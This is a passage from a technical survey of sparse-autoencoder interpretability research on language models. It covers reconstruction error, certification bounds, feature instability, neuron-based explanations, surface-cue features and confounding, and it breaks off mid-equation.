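To check that the moving cutoff was responsible, Li also predicted every score but compared it with the old cutoff. This gave a median error of 0.516, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph, averaged over three intervention strengths on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M.

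The margin graph is more useful for locating the error than for routine use. On a graphics processor, it took 10.3 milliseconds to compute 48 interventions at one position, while rerunning the layer, which gives the exact activations, took 2.9 milliseconds. Its advantage over the attribution graph also shrinks when a researcher ablates several features together. When all 16 active features were ablated on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, its median error was 0.670, slightly worse than the attribution graph's 0.631.

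### Why better feature predictions gave worse output predictions

Li next tested whether the more accurate activations also predict the model's output. The task was subject–verb agreement, measured by the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms. For each ablation at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, Li wrote the predicted layer 4 activations into the model, ran the remaining layers, and compared the resulting change in logit difference with the change the ablation caused. Over 4,893 ablations, the average error was 0.146 for the attribution graph and 0.285 for the margin graph. The margin graph did worse than predicting no change, which gave an average error of 0.237.

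The reason lies in the reconstruction error, which Li kept at its value from before the ablation. In the four-feature example, "emphasis" was inactive at first, so its 1.00 was part of the reconstruction error. After the swap, the features include "emphasis" and the error contains the 1.05 of "praise". Adding the old error to each graph's predicted features gives these vectors:

| Vector after the ablation | film vocabulary | praise | emphasis | sarcasm |
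|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 2.90 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 0.20 |
| Attribution graph's features plus old error | 2.90 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Margin graph's features plus old error | 2.90 | 0 | 2.08 | 0.20 |

The margin graph gets the features exactly right, but the combined vector counts "emphasis" twice and omits "praise". The attribution graph misses the swap in both places, and the two mistakes almost cancel. Similarly, in the real SAEs, the features that switched on or off accounted for a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the whole change in the model's activation vector, and a change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess.

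So the test shows that new features do not fit with an old error, not that the attribution graph describes the features better. Updating the error too would require the actual activation vector, which would make the prediction unnecessary.

The same problem affects longer paths. Li predicted the effect of an intervention two layers later by translating it into feature activations at the middle layer and back. The relative error was 0.884 with the attribution graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. Following the full activation vector through both layers reduced the relative error to 0.053. The translation into features had dropped the change to the reconstruction error, which contained most of the information needed for the second step.

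These results come from very small models and one task, but they are a reason to be cautious about explanations of the form "this feature activated that one, which produced the answer", because each intermediate feature may have switched on or off for reasons that hardly affected the model.

### When the reconstruction error contains the cause

To first order, the SAE's reconstruction error contributes $g_t \cdot (h_t - \hat h_t)$ to an output score, where $h_t$ is the activation vector, $\hat h_t$ is its reconstruction and $g_t$ is the gradient of the score with respect to $h_t$. This contribution depends on the error's direction as well as its size. If the SAE reconstructs the activation vector $(10, 1)$ as $(10, 0)$, the error contains only about 1% of the vector's squared length. But if the score depends only on the second entry, an explanation based on the features would miss the entire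 cause.

Real errors are often larger than this. Li's public TopK SAEs left between 6% and 17% of the variance unexplained. These figures measure how much of the vector is missing but don't show whether the missing part affected a particular output.

An error node in an attribution graph shows the layer and position of the missing part and estimates how strongly it affected the output. Without error nodes, the named features may look like the complete cause. But an error node does not show what information the error contains. The error could come from a concept that the dictionary lacks, or from a feature such as "emphasis" that the dictionary contains but the TopK rule cut off. A researcher can check for the second case by looking at the highest-scoring inactive features.

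The graph also does not show which words produced the error. A researcher can partly fill this gap by applying the token-to-feature formulas to the error's contribution, with the gradient held fixed. The resulting scores might show that the error depended on "superb", but they would not identify a concept that links the word to the answer.

### What the certification framework guarantees

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal offer a way to test whether an SAE's reconstruction is good enough overall. They replace the activation vectors at one layer with their reconstructions and let the rest of the model run as usual. On separate calibration text, they collect every feature that is ever active into a pool. Their theorem then limits the original model's average loss on new text. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over a random sample of $N$ test sequences,

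$$R(M) \le \hat R(h_G) + \hat\epsilon + \Delta\,(\hat\eta + c_N), \qquad c_N = \frac{2\sqrt{\ln(3/\delta)} + \sqrt{\ln(6/\delta)}}{\sqrt{2N}}$$

Here $R(M)$ is the original model's average loss, and $\hat R(h_G)$ is the measured loss when the model runs on reconstructions that use only features from the pool. The term $\hat\epsilon$ is the average gap in loss between the original model and the model with unrestricted reconstructions. The term $\hat\eta$ is the share of test sequences that need a feature outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the width of the range of possible losses. The term $c_N$ accounts for sampling error and shrinks as $N$ grows.

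The theorem assumes that the test sequences are independent samples from the same source as the new text, and that the model, the SAE and the pool are fixed before the test. It also needs a loss with an upper limit, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix the model's predictions in equal parts with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. They count the certificate as informative if the right-hand side is below the loss of a predictor that gives every token the same probability.

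They applied this to eight layers of Llama 3 8B, seven of which are shown in the table. The original model's loss is 5.29 bits and the uniform predictor's is 16.97. The lowest possible bound is the value the bound would have with unlimited test data.

| Layer | Same top token as the original model | Loss with reconstruction (bits) | Lowest possible bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 15.72 | 26.29 |
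| 12 | 14.7% | 12.13 | 19.32 |
| 16 | 18.1% | 10.72 | 17.05 |
| 20 | 36.2% | 8.73 | 12.52 |
| 24 | 46.6% | 7.90 | 10.72 |
| 28 | 49.6% | 7.84 | 10.55 |
| 30 | 67.0% | 6.21 | 7.17 |

No amount of test text can produce an informative certificate for layers 4 to 16. This is partly because reconstructions at these layers are less accurate, even when compared over the same short stretch of the model. Later layers then amplify the error. The layers of GPT-2 Small differed much less. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal applied the same TopK rule to every SAE without assuming that it matched the training rule, so a mismatch could explain some of the distortion.

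The bound is loose because it includes the reconstruction gap twice, once in the loss with reconstruction and again in $\hat\epsilon$. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that testing the original model directly gives a tighter limit on its loss, but that test doesn't involve an SAE.

Passing certification is a weak standard for explanations. Layer 20 can receive an informative certificate even though the reconstruction changes the model's top prediction almost two times out of three. The guarantee is also an average over many texts, so it does not cover any single answer. In one example, the model completes a short argument with "silent". It predicts an exclamation mark when layer 12 is reconstructed, but correctly predicts "silent" when layer 24 is. In another, the original model starts the word "insoluble", but it predicts "a" when layer 24 is reconstructed, although layer 24 passes. It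 is therefore safer to treat a failed certificate as a warning about all explanations from that layer than to treat a passed one as support for any of them. For a single explanation, a researcher can at least check that the reconstruction gives the same answer on that prompt.

### Different training runs, different features

Different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations accurately. An SAE's training starts from random values set by a seed, and earlier studies found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn partly different features. Li measured how this affects explanations, using SAEs trained from six seeds on the same two layers of Pythia-70M.

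Li rewrote each feature direction of one SAE as a combination of a few directions from a second SAE. A single direction from the second SAE was enough for only 20% of the first SAE's directions. Li then used these combinations to rebuild the first SAE's attribution graph from the second's. The score was 1 minus the squared error divided by the squared size of the original graph. For features active in the first SAE, it was 0.85 when the second graph kept all its features and 0.47 when the second graph kept only its active features, as attribution graphs normally do.

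Most of this loss involved features just below the cutoff. Restoring the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random 10% recovered 11%. Two researchers could therefore get different graphs for the same prompt partly because a "praise" feature falls just above the cutoff in one SAE and its equivalent falls just below it in the other. Changing only the order of the training data, with the same starting values, caused almost as large a loss. Li's own SAEs were trained on about 200 million activations, far fewer than the 8.2 billion tokens used for most of the public ones, and longer training might make them agree more.

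### Features that recur across sizes and data

If every training run gave an unrelated dictionary, there would be little reason to read meaning into any feature. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that part of the dictionary is stable. They assume that each representation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a much larger set:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

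Here $a_i$ is a direction, $z_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature is present in text $x$, and at most $K$ of the $M$ values are above zero. Peng and colleagues proved that no other exact dictionary has the same size and limit $K$ under certain conditions, including that the texts cover a rich variety of combinations of features. They also proved that no exact dictionary can have a limit below $K$, and that any exact dictionary with fewer than $M$ features needs at least $2K$ of them for some texts.

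An SAE has far fewer features than $M$, so it cannot learn them all. The theory predicts that it learns the most common ones first. An SAE with $m$ features should recover feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where the features are in order from most to least common, $p_i$ is the share of texts in which feature $i$ is present, and $C$ is a constant. Small SAEs should therefore share many features with larger ones, and SAEs trained on different text should share the features common in both.

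Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different text, 26–59% of features matched. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure was at most 15%.

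Size still affects what an explanation contains. Peng and colleagues followed the feature for inputs that begin with the letter "a" and measured how often it was active on inputs with three longer prefixes:

| SAE size | Active on "ab" | Active on "ap" | Active on "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The middle-sized SAE had separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", each of which also absorbed part of the "a" direction. A reader of its explanations might conclude that the model did not represent the first letter of "about". The gap disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed more active features per text, which suggests that too strict a limit on active features caused it.

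Small SAEs can also merge concepts. One feature in a 4,096-feature SAE was active on the word "transform", on electrical transformers and on a question about the Transformers franchise. The largest SAE had separate features for these.

The evidence does not settle how stable features are across seeds. Peng and colleagues varied the size and the data, and they leave residual streams, which most explanations of language models use, for future work. Their theoretical guarantee is also weak. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, making an SAE four times larger only doubles the number of features it is guaranteed to recover. Rare features, which a specific explanation may need most, are the least likely to be stable.

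Even a perfect dictionary could give misleading connections between features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies connections that arise because many features must share the limited dimensions of the residual stream. The weights may strongly connect two features that never appear together in real text. A graph for one prompt omits such a connection because one of the features is inactive. If two features connected in this way are both active, the connection affects the model but may be irrelevant or harmful to its task. A faithful graph should include that connection, and a reader could mistake it for something the model learned to do.

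### What SAEs find in random models

A stable, readable feature may also reflect the text more than the model. Sparse autoencoders and input attribution can both produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares false positives in work on neural networks to those in a 2009 brain-scanning study. Researchers in that study showed a dead salmon photographs of people and found "active" regions, because the standard analysis of the time did not correct for the very large number of comparisons.

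Even an untrained language model gives each token its own random embedding and adds it to the residual stream. Every position that contains "superb" therefore shares a direction, which an SAE can learn as a feature. The feature's top-activating passages would all contain "superb", so a label based on them would predict its activation well. The good score would reflect a regularity in the text that the random weights merely preserved.

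These results show that good reconstruction and a predictive label are insufficient evidence of learned computation, since an SAE trained on a random model can have both. They don't show that SAEs trained on real models find only artefacts. A trained model also uses the identity of its input words, so a feature for "superb" may play a real part in its answers. Peng and colleagues' main tests did not compare the features they found to be stable with those from a random model, and shared structure in the text could account for some of the matches.

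Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. For SAE features, a natural alternative is a model with random weights. If the same procedure gives equally convincing results on that model, a researcher needs other evidence, such as ablation, to claim that training produced the feature or that the trained model uses it.

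### Explaining models with neurons instead

In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and in Anthropic's fellowship programme argued for explaining models through their own neurons, which would avoid training a dictionary. Arora and colleagues had already built a method that uses gradient-based attribution to trace circuits through MLP neurons.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October), Cammarata disputes the usual explanation of polysemantic neurons and argues that most neurons that seem to combine unrelated concepts have grown from one function into related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, about 90% had one main function. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis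 and notes that the figure depends on what counts as one function and how many weak activations the audit includes.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's experts raised its loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it strongly or was random text. That comparison is fairly easy. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, which recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. Tigges and colleagues still found some truly polysemantic neurons.

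In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. The inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automated description of the neuron's activating text did not mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

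The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests practical uses of neurons. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The main advantage of using neurons instead of SAE features in explanations is that the model itself computes their activations. The MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, plus any constant, so that step introduces no reconstruction error. The result also does not depend on an SAE's seed, size or selection rule. Token attribution works the same way as for SAE features, but it explains a neuron's activation instead.

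The number of neurons needed is a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token if their loss is to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed about 14,000 neurons (37.9%) and the largest about 286,000 (21.5%). Tigges and colleagues' figures for the model that Goodfire tested left out an expert that is always active. When that expert is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, up from roughly 8% in the original calculation.

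These counts concern the model's predictions on text in general, and ranking neurons by activation may keep many that contribute little, so the counts don't show that explaining one answer takes 286,000 neurons. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for circuits identified with attribution, so both findings can be right. Still, a short explanation would have to leave out most neurons, and their combined effect could be large. The omitted neurons would then play the same role as an SAE's reconstruction error, except that a researcher could examine each one.

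Neurons also cover only part of the model, so an explanation of how "superb" affected "positive" would need to include attention and the token embeddings too. Using neurons instead of features still requires choosing a baseline, and first-order estimates still have errors. A neuron's description can be as wrong as a feature's label, since both usually start from the texts that most activate the neuron or feature.

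## Features that respond to surface cues instead of the concept they are named for

Researchers often use contrastive selection to find a feature for a particular concept. They compare a set of texts that contпain the concept with a set that doesn't, and pick the features whose activations differ most. Any other difference between the two sets can mislead this method. Suppose a researcher looks for a "praise" feature by comparing favourable film reviews with plot summaries. Reviews mention acting far more often than summaries do, so a feature for words about acting would separate the two sets well, and the researcher might label it "praise".

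In "The plot drags, but the acting is superb", token-to-feature attribution would correctly trace this feature's activation to "acting", even though the feature's label is wrong. A careful reader might notice the error, since "acting" is not a word of praise. If the feature detected emphatic adjectives instead, the highlighted word would be "superb", and a reader could not detect the error from the explanation.

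*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compares the features associated with a language in its usual script with those found when the same sentences are written in Latin letters. In Gemma 2 2B, the two sets overlapped little, so a feature labelled "Hindi" may detect the Devanagari script rather than the language. The romanised text also shared almost no features with English, so the model was not simply processing it as English.

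### Why sparsity can favour the cue

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that sparsity makes such mistakes more likely. They studied the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. Such text contains stock words such as "wait" and "let", while the content and phrasing of the steps vary widely. Their simplified model of an activation vector on reasoning text has one part for each:

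$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ represents the cue, which is the same in every text. The random vector $g$ represents everything that varies. It has an average squared length of 1 and spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions. All $k$ directions are at right angles to each other.

Ma and colleagues then give the SAE a perfect dictionary $W$, with one feature for each of the $k$ directions, and choose the activations $z$ that minimise

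$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

This is the squared reconstruction error plus the usual penalty on total activation. Without the penalty, the SAE would reproduce $h$ exactly. With it, the best solution moves every entry towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and removes any entry smaller than that. The cue keeps an activation of $a - \lambda/2$, provided that $a$ is larger than $\lambda/2$. The varied part is divided among so many directions that each entry is small, with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, and most entries disappear. The theorem limits how much of the varied part survives on average:

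$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_{2:k} \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; b^2\,\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Here $z_{2:k}$ holds the activations for the varied directions, and $u$ is the cutoff $\lambda/2$ divided by the typical size of one varied entry. In the example below, the cue and the varied part are equally large ($a = b = 1$), and $\lambda = 0.2$. The percentages are shares of each part's original squared length.

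| Varied directions | Typical entry | Cue kept | Varied part kept | Theorem's limit on the varied part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 81% | 15% | 48% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 81% | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| 900 | 0.03 | 81% | 0.04% | 0.3% |

A second theorem covers TopK SAEs. If the SAE keeps $K$ features, the expected share of the varied part that it keeps is at most

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\big(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\big)$$

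With 50 active features and 10,000 varied directions, this limit is 11%.

Ma and colleagues offer the theory as motivation, since it covers a fixed, ideal dictionary and not how an SAE learns one. It also assumes that the stable direction belongs to a word. If a language model used one stable direction for "checking an earlier step", the same mathematics would apply to that direction. The even spread of $g$ is another strong assumption, because SAEs are based on the idea that any one text involves only a few concepts. Experiments are still needed to show whether the features researchers find are cues, since the theorems only explain why a stable cue would survive.

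### Inserting the cue into ordinary text

The experiments used two collections of reasoning text, one of difficult mathematics problems (s1K) and one of general questions, and compared each with general web text. Ma and colleagues took 1,000 texts from each collection, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They ranked features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average activations on reasoning text and other text, divided by their pooled standard deviation:

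$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

For each combination of model, layer and reasoning collection, the 100 features with the highest $d$ became the candidates. Their average $d$ ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so they separated the two kinds of text fairly well. But in the Gemma 3 models, the lists for the two reasoning collections shared only 11 to 32 features, so many candidates were specific to one collection's subject or style.

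To test the candidates, the researchers found the tokens on which each feature was most active in reasoning text and inserted a few of them into web text. They tried eight insertion methods, such as placing three tokens at the start, scattering them, or inserting one three-token phrase. For each method, they compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones, again using Cohen's $d$, and classified the feature by its largest effect. The last two columns cover the 14 main configurations.

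| Category | Effect of insertion | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d \ge 0.8$, $p < 0.01$ | 23–66% | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | $0.5 \le d < 0.8$, $p < 0.01$ | 6–16% | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | $0.2 \le d < 0.5$, $p < 0.05$ | 14–25% | 18% |
| Context-dependent | $d < 0.2$ or $p \ge 0.05$ | 10–55% | 26% |

Ma and colleagues summarise these results by saying that a few inserted tokens activated 45–90% of candidates across 22 configurations. That range combines the first three categories, so it includes weak effects, and it holds only for the 14 main configurations. The share was 43–83% in six others, which used Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models, and 95% and 96% in the last two, which ranked the features by other measures. Large effects were much less common in the Gemma 2 models, at 1–8% of candidates.

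The paper compared the altered text with unaltered text, so part of the effect could come from inserting any tokens. In the one configuration where the paper compares the methods, placing tokens at the start had the largest effect for 70% of features. Inserting unrelated tokens in the same place would show how much the particular words matter.

In that same configuration, the average activation was 417 on web text and 558 on reasoning text. Inserting a few words into the web text raised the average to 550, almost its level on reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, but this was still less than half of its value on reasoning text, 144.

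### Counterexamples and paraphrases

A feature can pass the insertion test and still respond to style, since a style may take more than three words to imitate. Ma and colleagues therefore took up to 20 context-dependent features per configuration and asked Gemini 3 Pro to find exceptions. Gemini saw the feature's top tokens and several reasoning passages with the activation at each token, and proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of test text:

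- text without reasoning that fits the proposed pattern, which counted as a false positive if the activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on the original passages
- paraphrases of the passages that most activated the feature, which counted as false negatives if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum

The search stopped after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds. Gemini then used all the results to decide whether the feature was a genuine reasoning feature. It rejected all 248 features from the main configurations, 236 with high confidence. It also rejected 126 features from the other eight configurations.

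One feature was active when a passage worked through a calculation in separate steps, but also on instructions for packing china that used the words "separately" and "individually". Another responded to first-person plans with adverbs such as "effectively" and "thoroughly", whether the text was about answering a question or stocking a break room with coffee. Labels such as "planning a solution" would mislead readers about when these features are active.

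Some of the test texts are ambiguous. A plan for packing china in a sensible order involves a little reasoning, so whether it counts as a false positive depends on how one defines reasoning. The paraphrases can also change more than the wording. In one original passage, the writer examines the numbers in a problem about stickers and concludes that subtraction is needed, while the paraphrase presents the method as already known. If the feature tracks deciding what to do next, it should be inactive on the paraphrase.

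Searching for failures also doesn't show how often they happen, because a feature that is inactive on three paraphrases could still be active on most others. Running the same search on features with undisputed labels, such as one for French text, would show how often it rejects a correct label.

### A feature for "wait" may still affect reasoning

Ma and colleagues define a genuine reasoning feature strictly. It must activate reliably on text that involves reasoning, stay inactive on other text that contains the same phrases, and hardly change in activation when someone rewords the reasoning. To meet this definition, one feature must track a broad behaviour that includes arithmetic, deduction and planning. A model could instead reason with many narrower features, none of which meets the definition. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that a single feature might respond to both a cue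 and some aspect of reasoning.

The tests are therefore evidence against labeling these features "reasoning", but the features may still play a part in reasoning. In most of the experiments, the model read short prewritten excerpts, so the activations don't show what the features do when the model solves a problem itself.

The steering check was the exception. The researchers took the three highest-ranked features for one layer of Gemma 3 12B and added each one separately, at twice its maximum activation. Accuracy on competition mathematics problems was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three features. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The paper's abstract calls the changes minimal, which does not fit the first two GPQA results. Guessing among GPQA's four options would give about 25%, so in those two cases the model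 probably often failed to give a usable answer. Steering this strong may simply have disrupted the model, so the check gives little evidence about whether the features play a role in reasoning.

Surface words can change how a model reasons. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that models trained on two styles of reasoning went back over their steps more often, wrote longer answers and did better on mathematics when they began with "Okay" or "Alright". A feature that detects "Okay" could be part of that process. It would then be correct to say that "Okay" activated the feature and that the feature led the model to check its work, even though the feature would fail every test for a reasoning feature.

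The word "wait" also has more than one use. According to *Oops, Wait* (2026), "wait" usually introduces a change of approach before the probability of the final answer jumps, while after the jump the model is mostly rechecking an answer it already has. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) argues that such words can lead models to make redundant checks. A feature active on every "wait" would therefore be a poor indicator of whether the model was correcting a mistake.

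In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on a reasoning model and its base version. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models. They used first-order attribution at the position before "wait" to find the 50 features that most raised the word's probability and the 50 that most lowered it.

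Steering with many features in the first group made the model only repeat "wait", as one would expect from features that represent the word itself. Steering with several features in the second group changed the reasoning, for example by making the model return to its first approach or express uncertainty. These examples came from a single prompt, and some of the steered text was barely coherent.

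In a larger test on 100 mathematics problems, Troitskii and colleagues steered with four features, one at a time, and responses became 21–45% longer. Accuracy stayed close to the original 81% for three features and fell to 61% for the fourth. Features related to "wait" can therefore affect how a model reasons, but there is no sign that these four improve its reasoning. Troitskii and colleagues selected features by their effect on the output, whereas Ma and colleagues selected them by activation, so their results don't contradict each other.

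### Features for a single word

The simplest surface feature detects one word. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for such features in public SAEs by examining the 20 tokens that most activated each one. A feature qualified if it met three conditions:

- its highest activation exceeded the second highest by at least 30% of the highest
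- one word and its variants filled at least 60% of the 20 places
- the word was complete, not a fragment

Few features qualified: only 364 of about 295,000 across the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, and 91% of those 364 were in the first layer. Cho and colleagues report this as 1.48% because they divide by the number of features in one layer. Calculated the same way, the figure for Gemma 2 9B was 0.14%, or about 23 features in the whole model. Most surface cues are therefore likely to be phrases, formats or groups of related words, like those in the reasoning study. The count also depends on the criteria, and allowing fragments raises it to 4,227 in GPT-2 Small.

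Some features respond to a single word, but their labels don't always include that word. In GPT-2 Small, only 64% of the existing labels for such features did. Some of the other labels may name a close synonym, but a reader who saw only the label might expect the feature to cover a broader concept.

To test whether such features affect the model, Cho and colleagues ablated them in seven combinations of model and SAE. They identified the features with a separate method based on each feature's direction. In 178 of 208 layers, ablation significantly lowered the logit of the feature's own word. The average drop was 0.52 for numbers but only 0.06 for ordinary nouns.

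A feature that only detects a word can thus be causally important, at least for predicting that word. The experiment does not show whether the feature matters for other outputs, such as the verdict on a film. The effect also depended on the SAE. With one family of SAEs, the word returned to near its original rank in 96–98% of cases after ablation, so a small effect with those SAEs doesn't mean the model ignores the word.

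### When attribution exposes a shortcut

Combining features with token attribution can also reveal that a model relies on a surface cue. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) introduces ClassifSAE, an SAE trained together with a small classifier. The classifier has to reproduce the language model's decisions from a subset of the features, which encourages the SAE to put the information needed for those decisions in that subset. The researchers assign each feature to the category of text in which it is most active on average, so these labels also come from comparing sets of text.

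Le Bail and colleagues applied ClassifSAE to Pythia-1B after fine-tuning it to sort news stories into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. One story reported that Lithuania had beaten the United States at Olympic basketball, and the model put it under World. Three features in the subset were active, two for Sports and one for World. They used integrated gradients to explain each activation. The string "(AFP) AFP", which credits the news agency Agence France-Presse, strongly activated the World feature. They suggest that the string often appears in world news.

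The label "World" alone would have suggested that the model treated the match as an international event. Token-to-feature attribution suggests a more useful explanation, that the model learned to associate a news agency with a category. If the attribution is right, the language model itself relies on this cue, so the error is not only in the feature's label, and other stories with the same credit may also be misclassified.

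This is a single example, and Le Bail and colleagues caution that gradient attributions are noisy and often spread over many words. Their ablations give some general support for the link from features to decisions. For this model and dataset, ablating a ClassifSAE feature on texts where it was active changed the predicted category 22% of the time on average, compared with 3% for a standard TopK SAE. Deleting "(AFP) AFP" from the basketball story and checking whether the answer changes to Sports would test the explanation directly.

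Attribution exposed this shortcut because the highlighted string is obviously unrelated to the meaning of "world news". It would help much less with the reasoning features, because a highlight on "first, I need to" looks appropriate for a feature labelled "planning" even if the feature detects only the phrase.

### Changes of wording and format

The paraphrases in the reasoning study show that rewording can switch a feature off, but not how often ordinary rewording does so. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this rate in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, without the feature's label, and asked it for ten similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new passages that activate it.

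One test used an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features. Of 1,347 features whose labels predicted activations well, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth. Human judges compared the passages that failed to activate a feature with the original examples and found 79% indistinguishable in content, close to the 83% for real examples. The failures therefore came mostly from the features, not from badly written passages.

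These figures suggest that most well-labelled features still activate when the text is reworded. However, Tian and colleagues excluded about 79% of the features they sampled, mainly those that were rare or became inactive when the surrounding text was shortened. The excluded features may well be less reliable. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs.

A feature can fail on a paraphrase without being a surface cue. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often a feature stayed active when the meaning was preserved. As they increased both the size of the SAE and the number of active features, sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare features and from 0.998 to 0.956 for common ones. They then varied the two settings separately:

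| Setting | Values | Sensitivity of rare features |
|---|---|---|
| Active features per position | 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
| Total features | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

Allowing more features to be active improved the reconstruction but made rare features less reliable, because more of them sat just above the TopK cutoff. Small changes can switch off features there, as in Li's experiments. Features closest to the cutoff became inactive in 94% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. The reasoning study's false negatives probably have another cause, since they involved the passages that activated each feature most strongly. Huang and colleagues also note that some features may be meant to represent wording, in which case they should switch off after a paraphrase.

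Changing the text around a request can affect SAE features more than editing the request itself. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) added irrelevant context to 1,000 prompts, reformatted them, or made small edits to their words and punctuation. They always measured activations at the same token of the original request. In all 27 SAEs, from eight language models, changes to context and format had a larger recurring effect than small edits. Features that had shifted in one direction on some versions of a prompt shifted the same way on 95% of new versions, compared with 76% for randomly chosen features.

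Because of these shifts, an explanation of one version of a prompt may name features that are weak or absent in another. The shifts don't prove that the labels are wrong, since a new context may justify representing the same request differently. Mei and Ma also trained simple classifiers on SAE features to detect harmful requests. Changing the context, format or wording altered 4–10% of their decisions. Restoring about 20 features to their original values corrected 72% of the resulting errors, but this changed only the classifiers' input, not the language model's computation.

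## Confounding: when correlated features and tokens hide the cause

Suppose a model's output score is 3B, where B is a feature that is either on (1) or off (0). Another on/off feature, A, has no effect on the output. Each feature is on in half of all prompts, and the two agree in 90% of prompts. Because B usually matches A, the output averages 2.7 when A is on and 0.3 when A is off. Regressing the output on A therefore gives a slope of 2.4, even though ablating A doesn't change the output.

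Two features are confounded when something else, such as the same words in the prompt, activates both. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bird classifier that might activate the concept "has red plumage" for every cardinal while its prediction depends on "has crest".

In the small example, a regression on both A and B would give the right slopes, 0 and 3, because the features differ in 10% of prompts. With a real SAE, a researcher would choose from thousands of features and might leave out the one that matters. The cause could also lie in the reconstruction error, which no feature represents.

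### Testing whether a token acted through a feature

Now suppose that one token in a prompt switches on both A and B. Deleting the token turns off A and lowers the output by 3. If a researcher deletes the token but holds A at its original value of 1, the output still falls by 3. The token therefore did not act through A, even though it activated A and the output depended on the token.

This is a mediation test. Let $x$ be the prompt and $x'$ the same prompt with the token replaced by a baseline. Let $a$ and $a'$ be the activations of A on the two prompts. The full test compares three effects:

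$$\begin{aligned}
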